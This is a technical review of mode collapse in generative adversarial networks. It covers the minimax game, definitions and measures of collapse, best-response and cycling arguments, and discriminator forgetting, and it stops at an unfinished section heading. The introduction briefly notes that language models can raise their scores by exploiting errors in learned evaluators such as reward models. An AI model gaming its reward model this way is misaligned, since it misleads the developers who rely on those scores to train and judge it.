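# Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks and the exploitation of learned evaluators

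## How generative adversarial networks work and what counts as mode collapse

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples, such as images of faces. The other, the discriminator, receives a mix of real data and generated samples and estimates the probability that each item is real. Training pushes the discriminator towards correct estimates and the generator towards samples that the discriminator rates as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

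The best-known defect of GANs is mode collapse. A mode is a region where the data are concentrated, such as one digit in a collection of handwritten numerals. A collapsed generator may draw excellent ones and sevens but never an eight. The defect matters beyond image generation because a discriminator is a learned evaluator, a trained model whose score is used to train another model. Developers of language models also use learned evaluators, chiefly reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a response. A language model can also raise its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors.

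### The game and its solution

Write G(z) for the sample that the generator makes from noise z, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate that x is real. The two networks play over a single quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real data and the second over noise. Updates to the discriminator raise V and updates to the generator lower it. G appears only in the second term, and there only inside D, so the generator never receives the training data. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, calls this a strange kind of reinforcement learning, in which the generator acts and receives a reward. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator also receives the gradient of the reward, meaning the direction in which a small change to the sample would raise it. The reward function also changes as the discriminator learns.

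Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The algorithm draws a batch of noise and a batch of real data, takes k gradient steps on the discriminator, then draws fresh noise and takes one step on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues set k to 1 in their experiments. Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step would take far too much computation and would cause overfitting on a finite dataset.

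Suppose, though, that the discriminator did reach its optimum. At a point x where the data have density p_data(x) and the generator has density p_G(x), the discriminator's choice affects V only through p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)). That expression is largest at

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

Where the generator puts three times as much probability as the data do, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/4. Where real data lie and the generator never goes, it outputs 1. Substituting this discriminator into the value function leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

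V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_G)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is built from the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), which is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. The JSD averages the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Against an optimal discriminator, the generator therefore has one best output distribution, the data distribution. When the generator matches it, D equals 1/2 everywhere.

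Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that p_G converges to p_data if the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step and the updates act directly on the distribution p_G. Real training meets neither condition, because it updates the weights of two finite networks and the discriminator is always somewhat short of its optimum. The theorem therefore does not rule out collapse in practice, but it does narrow the possible causes to the ways in which real training differs from the idealised game.

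Most generators depart from the formula by using the non-saturating loss, which maximises log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples so confidently that log(1 − D(G(z))) gives the generator almost no gradient.

### Two failures under one name

Goodfellow's tutorial defines mode collapse as a generator mapping many different noise inputs to the same output. He adds that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when many images share a colour scheme or show the same dog from several angles. The 2014 paper had warned that collapse could happen if the generator trained too long without a discriminator update. Many experimenters instead use the term to mean that the generator fails to produce part of the data. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that trains on pictures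 of animals, including lizards, but never generates a lizard.

Lin, Khetan and colleagues point out that a generator can miss part of the data without mapping many inputs to the same output, and vice versa. For example, a generator could turn every noise input into a different picture and cover every animal except lizards. Another could ignore half of its noise coordinates, so that vast numbers of inputs give identical pictures, and still reproduce the data distribution exactly from the other half. Nobody could find anything wrong with its samples. The researchers therefore define mode collapse by the distribution of outputs, regardless of how the generator maps noise to them.

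Researchers still use the terms "mode dropping" and "mode collapse" loosely. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mode dropping, meaning missing subsets of the data, from mode collapse, meaning a general lack of variety, but then uses the two terms interchangeably.

A more useful distinction is between losing whole modes and losing variety within them. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) call these inter-mode and intra-mode collapse, and show that fixing one can leave the other in place. In their clearest example, the target is spread evenly around a ring, so there are no separate modes to lose. They compared a plain GAN with one that had a gradient penalty, a common stabiliser that keeps the discriminator from becoming too steep around real data. The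 penalty raised recall, which measures whether generated samples reach the real data, from 0.754 to 0.948. Coverage, which measures how much of the real data the samples populate, rose only from 0.336 to 0.372, because the samples still bunched on narrow arcs.

Lin, Huang and Liu attribute mode collapse to the generator mapping many noise inputs to the same output. Coverage is computed from the outputs, so it cannot establish this cause on its own. Their better evidence is that coverage rose to 0.851 when they added a loss that rewards the generator for producing samples from which the noise input can be identified.

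### A definition that needs no modes

To count missing modes, someone has to decide where one mode ends and the next begins. For photographs nobody knows how to do this. Lin, Khetan and colleagues drop the geometry altogether. Let P be the data distribution and Q the generator's. The pair exhibits (ε, δ)-mode collapse, for 0 ≤ ε < δ ≤ 1, if there is some set S of possible outputs with

P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε

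For example, if δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, at least 30% of the data but at most 1% of the generated samples fall in S. Collapse is worse when δ is larger or ε is smaller.

S can be any set, such as all lizard pictures or the outer parts of every mode, so the definition also covers intra-mode collapse. For example, if the data forms eight well-separated round Gaussian clusters on a plane and a generator produces only the eight exact centres, the generator covers every mode. But about 61% of the data lies more than one standard deviation from the nearest centre, where the generator produces nothing, so the pair exhibits (0, 0.6)-mode collapse.

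Why not simply use a distance between P and Q? Lin, Khetan and colleagues answer with a small example based on total variation, the largest gap P(S) − Q(S) that any set S can show. Let the target P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and take two generators:

- Q1 is uniform on [0.2, 1]. It never produces anything in the lowest fifth.
- Q2 has density 0.6 on the lower half of the interval and 1.4 on the upper half. It reaches everything, in slightly wrong proportions.

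Q1 and Q2 are both at a total variation distance of exactly 0.2 from P. For Q1, the difference in probability is largest on [0, 0.2], where P assigns 0.2 and Q1 assigns 0. For Q2, it is largest on the lower half of the interval, where P assigns 0.5 and Q2 assigns 0.3. But at δ = 0.2, Q1 exhibits (0, 0.2)-mode collapse, while Q2 exhibits at worst (0.12, 0.2)-mode collapse, because it assigns probability 0.12 to any fifth of the interval taken from the lower half, where its density is lowest. A discriminator whose loss amounted to total variation would penalise Q1 and Q2 equally. With packing, where the discriminator classifies several samples jointly, the penalties differ.

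The tie is specific to total variation, which Lin, Khetan and colleagues chose because it simplifies the analysis. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from P is about 0.075 for Q1 and 0.021 for Q2, so the original GAN loss with an optimal discriminator would already be lower for Q2. KL divergence depends heavily on the direction of comparison. KL(P‖Q1) is infinite because Q1 gives zero probability to outcomes that occur a fifth of the time under P, while KL(Q1‖P) is only 0.22.

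The definition is hard to use as a practical test because it requires finding S. Searching the space of all images for S is infeasible, so experimenters use proxies.

### Counting modes

The crudest check for mode collapse is to look at some samples. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain that a viewer cannot notice missing modes when the data have more modes than there are samples on the screen. Dropping modes also tends to improve the pictures, since the generator can devote all its capacity to the most typical modes.

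With synthetic data, the locations of the modes are known. The two standard datasets are a ring of eight Gaussian clusters and a grid of twenty-five, both two-dimensional. In *VEEGAN*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017) set the counting rules that others adopted. Of 2,500 generated samples, those within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster centre count as "high quality". A mode counts as captured if its centre is the nearest one to at least one high-quality sample.

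Either number alone can be badly misleading. On the ring, a plain GAN captured only one of the eight modes, yet 99.3% of its samples were high quality, compared with 98.9% for real data. On the grid, a GAN with a modified training procedure captured an average of 23.6 of the 25 modes, but only 16% of its samples were high quality. It had scattered points so widely that some landed near almost every centre. The two numbers can mislead even together, because a generator that produces only the ring's eight centres would score perfectly on both.

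Baseline results on these toy datasets also vary widely between papers. The plain GAN of Srivastava and colleagues found one mode of the ring, while that of Lin, Khetan and colleagues, which had a different network design, found 6.3 on average. A remedy would therefore look much more effective when compared with the first baseline than with the second.

Stacked MNIST extends the idea to images. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and stacking three random digits as the red, green and blue channels of one picture gives 1,000 possible combinations, each treated as a mode. A separately trained classifier identifies the three digits in every generated image. *InfoMax-GAN* (2020), following the usual settings, sets a low threshold for success, counting a combination as recovered if it appears in at least one image. Srivastava and colleagues drew 26,000 samples, so a combination that should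 appear about 26 times counted as recovered even if it appeared only once.

Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the relative size of the two networks. Metz and colleagues found that ordinary GAN training recovered about 31 modes when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size and 628 when it was half. The benchmark now barely distinguishes between good methods. Srivastava and colleagues tested a standard convolutional GAN that reached 99 modes, whereas Huang and colleagues report all 1,000 with a small network and a newer loss.

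To measure how unevenly samples are spread across modes, experimenters also use the reverse KL divergence. They assign each generated sample to a mode, count the samples in each mode, and compute KL(generated‖data) from the frequencies. An even spread over k of the 1,000 combinations gives log(1000/k). The GAN with 99 modes had a divergence of 3.4, which corresponds to an even spread over only about 33 modes. An even spread over 99 would give 2.3, so most of those 99 modes must have been rare. Huang and colleagues reach 0.078, which is close to uniform.

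However, reverse KL penalizes omissions only lightly. A mode that the generator never produces adds nothing to the sum directly. It affects the result only because the other modes become slightly too frequent. Dropping one of a thousand combinations raises the divergence by 0.001, and dropping a hundred raises it by 0.105.

Both stacked-MNIST measures also fail to detect a lack of variety within a mode. A generator with only one drawing of each digit, combined at random, would score 1,000 with a divergence of zero. Srivastava and colleagues similarly chose not to count modes by class on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, because each category contains far too much variety to be one mode.

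### Counting duplicates

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) proposed a test for data without known modes, based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is better than even, although there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, repeats become likely once a sample reaches about the square root of the number of possibilities. In the test, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs from a batch of s generated images, and a person checks whether any pair is a duplicate. If batches of size s usually contain a duplicate, the generator can produce roughly s² distinct images.

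A standard GAN trained on 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced duplicates in batches of about 400 images, which implies that it could generate fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. The duplicates did not match their nearest neighbours in the training set, so the generator had not simply memorised photographs. On CIFAR-10, a different GAN produced duplicates within 50 images of frogs or cars, but needed 500 images of aeroplanes to do so.

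The s² estimate assumes that a generator produces its different images about equally often. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time and varied endlessly otherwise would fail the test at 20 samples. Arora and Zhang reply, reasonably, that such a generator is defective anyway. Poor image quality is a more practical obstacle, because neither the program nor the human inspector could compare blurry samples reliably. With bedroom pictures, the closest pairs were corrupted images that shared a noise pattern. The test also measures how many different images a generator makes without checking them against the training data, so a generator that made endless distinct cats but no lizards would pass even if the data included lizards.

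Measures for generated text can miss even total collapse. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a new distance between collections of text, tested such measures by taking 3,000 passages of web text and replacing more and more of them with copies of a single passage. Average token entropy, a common measure of diversity, stayed at 5.437 throughout. Generative perplexity, which measures quality by how predictable the text is to another language model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9.

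## Why a few outputs are the best reply to a discriminator that stands still

The usual explanation of mode collapse starts from something missing in the generator's objective. The discriminator scores every sample by itself, and the generator's loss is an average of those scores. A generator that has found one high-scoring picture therefore loses nothing by producing it every time. Spelled out, the argument runs:

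1. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's expected score is linear in its output distribution.
2. The best response therefore puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output or outputs.
3. Each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed.
4. The discriminator reacts too late or too weakly to stop the move.

So training drifts towards collapse. Steps 1 and 2 are mathematical. Most of the objections concern what steps 3 and 4 leave out in their description of training.

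### Why the best response is so narrow

Suppose there are finitely many possible outputs. The only part of the value function that depends on the generator is then the sum

Σ p_G(x) · log(1 − D(x))

With D fixed, log(1 − D(x)) is a constant for each output x. The sum is an average of these constants, weighted by the generator's probabilities. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the generator minimizes the sum by putting all its probability where log(1 − D(x)) is smallest, which is where D(x) is highest. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any mixture of them does equally well.

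In *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021) prove this for the original GAN, Wasserstein GANs, and f-GANs, which replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with related divergences. The same reasoning covers the non-saturating loss, which is also an average over samples, so switching between these losses doesn't make the best response any broader.

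This fits the observation in Goodfellow's tutorial that GANs also collapse when they approximately minimise KL(data‖generator), a divergence that heavily penalises missing modes. The argument about a fixed discriminator also applies to any fixed evaluator that scores outputs one at a time, including a reward model.

In ordinary training, the generator's gradient treats the discriminator's weights as constants. Metz and colleagues conclude that "each generator update step is a partial collapse towards a delta function", a distribution with all its probability on one point. Even with extra discriminator steps between generator updates, the generator's gradient still leaves out how the discriminator will respond. Unrolling accounts for that response. Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019) repeat the argument in their survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* and describe the cause of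 collapse as "rooted deeply in the concept of GANs".

### From the Helvetica scenario to the order of play

The idea dates from the first GAN paper, in which Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator. They called the resulting collapse "the Helvetica scenario". They compared keeping the two networks synchronized to training a Boltzmann machine, an older generative model that relies on a running chain of samples, which has to keep up with the model. They gave no derivation. They added that the discriminator stays near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough, a condition that later accounts often omit.

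Goodfellow's tutorial reframed the problem in terms of which network moves first. In the min-max version of the game, the generator moves first and the discriminator then gives its best reply, so the generator's best choice is the data distribution. In the max-min version, the discriminator moves first and stays fixed, so the generator should map every noise input to the output that the discriminator scores highest. Gradient training does not enforce either order. Goodfellow suggested that researchers use it hoping for min-max behaviour but often get max-min behaviour.

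Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, noted that several papers had asserted the best-response result without proving it. He proved it for any continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded data space, such as the space of greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1. These conditions guarantee that a highest score exists.

Barnett also found that if the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, the value of the game is −log 4 whatever the generator does, the same as at the min-max solution. Flokas and colleagues show that this flat discriminator is the best choice when the discriminator commits first. If the discriminator's highest score is m, the generator can put all its outputs where the discriminator gives that score, so the value is at most log m + log(1 − m), which is largest at m = 1/2.

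The game has the same value whichever player commits first, provided the generator can produce any distribution. If the generator commits first, it reaches that value only by matching the data distribution. The max-min solution, in which the discriminator commits first, allows collapse but doesn't favour it. A flat discriminator scores all outputs equally, so every generator is a best response, including a perfect one and one that repeats a single picture.

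This weakens Goodfellow's account as stated. Only uneven scores can push the generator towards one output, and the discriminator's scores are flat at the max-min solution. The account better describes earlier training, when the discriminator is still far from that solution.

The order can matter more for real networks. The equality of the two values depends on the generator being able to produce every blend of any two distributions it can produce, and a network with a fixed number of weights may not be able to do this. As an extreme case, suppose the data are split evenly between two outputs, A and B, and the generator can produce only all A or all B. The value of the game is then −0.95 if the generator commits first and −1.39 if the discriminator does.

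*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimisation models, makes the general point that the classical conditions for swapping min and max fail once both players are neural networks. Imposing the right order is also difficult. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) treats GANs as sequential games, in which the order of min and max matters, and notes that finding the global min-max point of a nonconvex-nonconcave function is NP-hard in general.

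### Two modes, worked through

Suppose the data is split evenly between modes A and B, and the generator currently produces A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The optimal discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45, and B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56. Because B scores higher, the generator's best response to this discriminator is to produce only B.

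If the generator does that and the discriminator refits, A scores 1 and B scores 1/3. Now the best response is all A.

| Generator's split (A/B) | Optimal score for A | Optimal score for B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.56 | all B |
| 0 / 1 | 1 | 0.33 | all A |
| 1 / 0 | 0.33 | 1 | all B |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any split |

A generator that jumps to its best response every time will alternate between the two modes forever. Yet the first discriminator's scores pushed the generator in the right direction, because it was making too little B. Moving only 0.1 of the probability from A to B would have reached the correct balance, where the scores are equal and don't push the generator toward either mode.

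With the discriminator's scores fixed, the generator keeps gaining as it moves past the even split, until all its output is B. Its part of the value function, which it tries to lower, is −0.688 at the start, −0.709 at the even split and −0.811 at all B. The full jump to B therefore lowers this value about six times as much as the correct step to the even split, but it raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.005 to 0.216.

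Small steps don't prevent mode collapse if the discriminator stays frozen for long enough. Suppose the generator starts at 0.6 A and 0.4 B, and each update moves 0.05 of the probability from one mode to the other. If the discriminator is refit after every update, the generator reaches balance in two updates and stops. Without refits, it passes balance and produces only B after twelve. Collapse depends on how much probability moves between refits. A generator that moves 0.2 at a time, with the discriminator refit after each step, swings between 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 without settling, but it keeps both modes.

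A slow discriminator makes the overshoot last longer. After the generator jumps to all B, the correct score for A rises from 0.45 to 1, and the correct score for B falls from 0.56 to 1/3. If the discriminator's scores move towards these new values at the same relative pace, A overtakes B when they have covered about 13% of the distance. Until then, the best response is still all B. After that, the generator does better by producing A, so in this example a slow discriminator naturally leads to mode cycling. A lasting collapse would need a discriminator that barely responds, or something else that keeps the generator where it is.

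### When treating the discriminator as fixed does no harm

There is a strong objection to the phrase "partial collapse". Write C for the value of the game when the discriminator is optimal for the current generator. As long as the discriminator can represent that optimum exactly, lowering C means lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A change in the generator's weights θ_G affects C directly and also through the discriminator's weights θ_D:

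dC/dθ_G = ∂V/∂θ_G + (∂V/∂θ_D) · (dθ_D/dθ_G)

At the discriminator's optimum, no small change in its weights raises V, so ∂V/∂θ_D is zero and the last term vanishes. This leaves the gradient that ordinary training uses, with the discriminator held fixed. By this result, an instance of the envelope theorem, ignoring an optimal discriminator's response introduces no first-order error, and a small generator step reduces the divergence from the data.

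In the two-mode example, this is compatible with a best response of all B. At the 0.6/0.4 split, moving probability from A to B lowers both C and the fixed-discriminator loss at a rate of 0.205 per unit moved. But C is a curve with its minimum at the even split, while the fixed-discriminator loss is the straight line tangent to that curve at 0.6/0.4. A short step along the line is ordinary gradient descent on C, but fully minimizing the fixed-discriminator loss moves all the probability to B, which is collapse.

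Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the term that ordinary training omits goes to zero when the discriminator is fully optimised between generator updates. The 2014 convergence proof also assumes a fully optimised discriminator, and requires sufficiently small updates to p_G. Most GANs use the non-saturating loss, whose gradient is not that of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but in the two-mode example it still points from A to B.

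*Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) derives that if the generator and the discriminator each reach their optimum in turn, the GAN collapses unless the ratio p_G/p_data is the same across all the data. This is compatible with the 2014 proof. The discriminator is optimal at every turn in both, but the generator takes a small step in the 2014 proof and jumps to its best response in the 2019 one. So collapse can happen even with a perfect discriminator, and updating the generator against a fixed discriminator is not enough to cause it. Explaining collapse also requires large steps, a discriminator that lags behind the generator, or one too weak to represent the right scores.

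A lagging discriminator is not enough on its own to cause mode collapse either. Flokas and colleagues analyse an idealised game with finitely many outputs, in which each player has one adjustable parameter per output. Both players follow their gradients simultaneously in infinitely small steps, so the discriminator always lags behind the generator. The generator's score is linear, and its updates ignore the discriminator's response. The generator still converges to the data distribution, as long as every output has some probability in the data.

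In their simulation with four outputs, the players overshot, so the distance to the solution rose at times before it shrank to zero. The original loss curves downwards in the discriminator's outputs, which damps the overshooting. The premises of the argument for collapse all hold in this game, yet it converges, so the argument must also specify how large the steps are and how far the discriminator lags behind.

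*A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) illustrates the role of step size with a generator that has a single weight a, which stretches its noise to cover the interval from −a to a. The generator collapses when a reaches zero. In one toy example, this happens because numerical error from a finite learning rate accumulates. In another, it happens because the discriminator's slope changes abruptly at one point. Neither example resembles a working image model, and the paper states that "how mode collapse occurs in practice remains a mystery".

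If discriminator lag were the main cause of mode collapse in real GANs, taking several discriminator steps for each generator step should help. Goodfellow reports that this does not usually bring a clear improvement. This is only weak evidence against the lag explanation, because he also estimates that fully optimising the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, so five steps instead of one would leave it nearly as far behind. But a discriminator trained until it separates real from generated samples perfectly can leave the generator with almost no gradient. Barnett and Wiatrak et al. both point to this conflict between reducing lag and preserving the gradient.

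### Samples cannot jump between modes

The two-mode example assumed that a generator can shift any amount of probability directly from A to B, which gradient training cannot do. Gradient training uses the slope of the discriminator's score at each generated sample to move that sample toward higher scores. A high score at B has no effect on a sample at A unless the score rises along the path between them.

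*Coulomb GANs* (2017), which proposes a loss modelled on electric charges, shows how a conventional GAN can get stuck. In its example, the data are split equally between two distant regions, and the generator has collapsed onto one of them. The optimal discriminator outputs 1 throughout the region with no generated samples and 1/3 in the other. The generator's best response to this fixed discriminator would be to move all its samples to the empty region. But once the generator has matched the shape of the data within its own region, the score there is constant, so the gradient is zero and the samples stay where they are. If some samples stray just outside the region, the discriminator easily distinguishes them from data, and its gradient pushes them back. The collapsed state is therefore a stable local equilibrium, even with an optimal discriminator.

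This counts against the best-response argument. The generator remains collapsed on outputs that score lower than the ones it has dropped, which is the opposite of exploiting the discriminator. The same flatness would also have prevented the collapse. If a generator is split 0.6/0.4 between two distant regions, its outputs score 0.45 everywhere in one and 0.56 everywhere in the other, with no slope in either, so it would keep its slightly wrong proportions indefinitely. If gaps in the data blocked all movement, generators would neither overshoot nor recover, and the missing modes would be the ones they failed to reach early on.

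Real discriminators are less flat than that, because a neural network of limited size usually gives a score that changes gradually across a gap. One update to the generator's weights also moves many samples at once. On the ring of eight clusters, Metz and colleagues observed an ordinary GAN's probability mass moving from cluster to cluster throughout training, so samples can evidently cross gaps, at least in two dimensions. The best response is where an unconstrained generator would end up, but a gradient step may move the generator only a little of the way there, or not at all.

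### Is the discriminator weak?

The discriminator makes no errors in the two-mode example, although the common explanation of collapse is that the generator produces outputs the discriminator happens to misjudge. When the generator makes too little B, a sample from B is more likely to be real than generated, and 0.56 is the correct probability. Goodfellow holds that GANs work because the discriminator estimates the ratio of the data density to the generator's density. A high score then marks something the generator produces too rarely, which is the information needed to correct the generator. The harm comes from training the generator on those scores for too long.

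Once the generator produces only B, the correct score for B is 1/3, and the discriminator's score of 0.56 is too high because it is out of date. This is a different fault from overrating an output after having every chance to adjust to the current generator.

These more serious faults are also plausible. Goodfellow notes that deep networks tend to give overconfident outputs, especially on inputs constructed to mislead them, and a generator that follows the discriminator's gradient is in effect constructing such inputs. One partial remedy is one-sided label smoothing, which trains the discriminator towards a target of about 0.9 instead of 1 for real data. This discourages extreme scores without reinforcing the generator's existing mistakes.

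An outdated score sends the generator to a real mode that it had neglected, so its samples should be good. A genuine flaw in the score can send it anywhere, including to images that resemble nothing in the data. The collapsed GAN that Srivastava and colleagues trained on the ring still placed nearly all its samples close to a cluster centre. That looks much more like the result of an outdated score, or of samples stuck in one region, than of a generator exploiting high scores for samples unlike the data.

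However, this is only one result on a two-dimensional dataset, where a discriminator has few places to go wrong. A discriminator for photographs has to score a vastly larger space from a limited number of examples, so genuine flaws are much more likely. Refitting the discriminator faster corrects an outdated score, but it corrects a genuine flaw only if the discriminator has the capacity and data to learn the right ratio.

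## Cycling, forgetting and generators that anticipate the reply

A collapsed generator often moves from one mode to another. Metz and colleagues observed this when they trained an ordinary GAN on the ring of eight Gaussian clusters. The clusters were tight, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a circle of radius 2, and the generator never put much probability on more than one at a time. Whenever the discriminator learned to reject samples on one cluster, the generator moved to another. A generator that drew handwritten digits one column at a time behaved similarly, moving from one digit-like blob to another.

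The two-mode example explains why the samples leave a mode. The generator overproduces that mode, so its score falls below the scores of the neglected ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains why the samples leave together, even though splitting up would match the data better. The discriminator processes each sample separately, so the gradient at a sample depends only on where that sample is. Once all the outputs sit on one point, they receive the same gradient, so the discriminator can move them around the space but can't separate them.

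This does not explain why the generator keeps moving between modes, or why it returns to modes that the discriminator has already learned to reject. One explanation is that gradient training makes the two competing networks cycle instead of converging. Another is that the discriminator forgets what it learned about earlier modes.

### The game V = xy

The simplest game that cycles is played with two numbers, x and y, and doesn't involve modes. The generator controls x and tries to lower V = xy, while the discriminator controls y and tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of V is y for the generator and x for the discriminator, so each player's move depends only on the other's position.

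Let the step size η be 0.1. If both players update at once, each using the other's old position, the rules are

x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = 0.1, each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01, so the players spiral outward. After 100 updates they are 64% further away than at the start. With any smaller step size they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

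Now let the discriminator update first, so that the generator uses its new position. The generator's rule becomes

x_new = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

The quantity x² + y² + ηxy then stays exactly constant. The players repeatedly trace a slightly flattened circle, taking about 63 updates each time, and never approach the centre.

Finally, let the generator allow for the discriminator's next step when it chooses its own. The discriminator is about to move to y + ηx, so the generator tries to lower x(y + ηx), which equals xy + ηx². The slope of this is y + 2ηx, so the rule is

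x_new = (1 − 2η²)x − ηy

This is one-step unrolling, the simplest version of the method that Metz and colleagues applied to GANs. Each set of rules amounts to multiplying the pair (x, y) by a 2 × 2 matrix, and the three matrices differ only in the top-left entry:

| Training rule | Top row | Bottom row | Squared radius multiplied by | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players at once | 1, −0.1 | 0.1, 1 | 1.01 | Spirals outward |
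| Discriminator first | 0.99, −0.1 | 0.1, 1 | 1.00 | Closed orbit |
| Generator unrolls one step | 0.98, −0.1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.99 | Spirals inward |

The multiplier is the determinant of the matrix. For the last two rules, the multiplier is an average over a lap, because the players move along flattened circles. A top-left entry below 1 acts like friction on x. An entry of 0.99 exactly cancels the outward drift, and 0.98 more than cancels it.

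Gidel, Berard and colleagues proved the results for simultaneous and alternating updates in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They also showed that when the players alternate, the average of all their past positions converges to the equilibrium, even though the players keep circling. With simultaneous updates, the average diverges too.

Another remedy is extrapolation. Both players take a trial step, measure their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from their original positions. At this step size, extrapolation multiplies the squared radius by 0.9901, almost the same as one-step unrolling, although neither player calculates how its move would change the other's. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that GAN practitioners mostly use alternating updates, so the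 closed orbit is closer to normal practice than the outward spiral.

Gidel and colleagues show that a Wasserstein GAN with a linear generator and a linear critic reduces to a game like the xy game. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, prove that Wasserstein GANs can circle an equilibrium forever. They also prove that the original GAN converges if it starts close enough to a good solution and meets several strong conditions. The xy game lacks the curvature that damps the original GAN's motion.

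However, their theorem doesn't cover a generator that has already collapsed far from the solution, as the one on the ring has. The xy game therefore shows that cycling can occur without a forgetful or weak discriminator, but it can't show how much of the cycling in a given GAN has the same cause.

### Discriminators that forget

In ordinary training, each discriminator update uses only real data and samples from the current generator. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, suggest that this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They treat the discriminator as learning a sequence of tasks, one for each stage of the generator. The generator could then return to an old mode because the discriminator no longer recognises samples there as fake. Thanh-Tung and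 Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, had independently reached the same view a few months earlier.

Thanh-Tung and Tran first examined the ring of eight Gaussians. While the generated samples were bunched together, the discriminator gave higher scores to points farther from them, whether or not those points were near real data. The gradients at all the samples therefore pointed in roughly the same direction, and the samples moved as a group. By update 3,500, the discriminator classified the samples from update 3,000 as real. The group circled the ring indefinitely.

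For images, they plotted the discriminator's score along a random line through each real image. Moving away from the image along this line adds noise, so a good discriminator's score should peak at the image itself. On MNIST, after 100,000 updates, the score fell steadily along the line instead of peaking, for every image they examined. After 200,000 updates, it rose steadily. All ten runs gave this result. The scores of fixed old fakes drifted up and down throughout training, apparently at random.

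Forgetting depended on the network and the data. With a convolutional network trained on celebrity faces, many real images were at local maxima of the discriminator's output, and the generator produced recognisable faces. The same design failed on CIFAR-10, where the slope of the discriminator's output again reversed during training.

Liang and colleagues measured forgetting more directly. They trained a GAN on MNIST and saved 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals. They then trained a new discriminator on the saved sets one after another, each time with real digits but without the earlier fakes. After each new set, the discriminator's accuracy on the previous fakes dropped steeply. This shows that it can forget under these conditions, but the test may exaggerate how abruptly forgetting happens in practice, because they trained the discriminator to convergence on each set, which normal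 GAN training doesn't do.

But a high score for an old fake is not always a sign of forgetting. If the old samples lay on a real cluster that the generator has since left, the optimal discriminator should now give that cluster a score of 1, because everything there is now real. This is how the generator returns to A in the two-mode example, where the discriminator makes no mistakes. A return to an old mode on the ring is therefore weak evidence of forgetting.

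The case is stronger for old fakes that don't resemble any real data. Where the data and the current generator both have zero probability, the formula for the optimal discriminator gives 0/0, so the loss does not preserve an earlier low score. The reversing slopes on MNIST fit this description better because they involve noisy images that don't resemble any real digit.

Thanh-Tung and Tran use a version of the Dirac GAN to show how forgetting could prevent convergence. All the real data are at 0, and the generator produces a single point, θ. For a small discriminator network with one hidden layer and bounded weights, they prove that when θ is positive, the score that best separates it from the data falls steadily from left to right. This score is higher to the left of 0 than at 0, so the generator moves past the data. The slope of the discriminator's score then reverses, and the process repeats.

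When they also trained the discriminator on one old fake from the opposite side, its score developed a peak at 0. The generator then settled near the data, apart from small fluctuations that they attribute to a large constant learning rate.

Collapse can also occur without forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran also tested a penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope towards zero along the lines between real and generated images. At a strength of 100, it kept the scores of old fakes consistently below 0.5. At a strength of 10, the real images remained on sharp peaks, with the score almost flat around them. Samples in the flat areas had no slope to follow, and the generator showed mild mode collapse without forgetting. This resembles the trap in the Coulomb GAN example.

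### Giving the discriminator a memory

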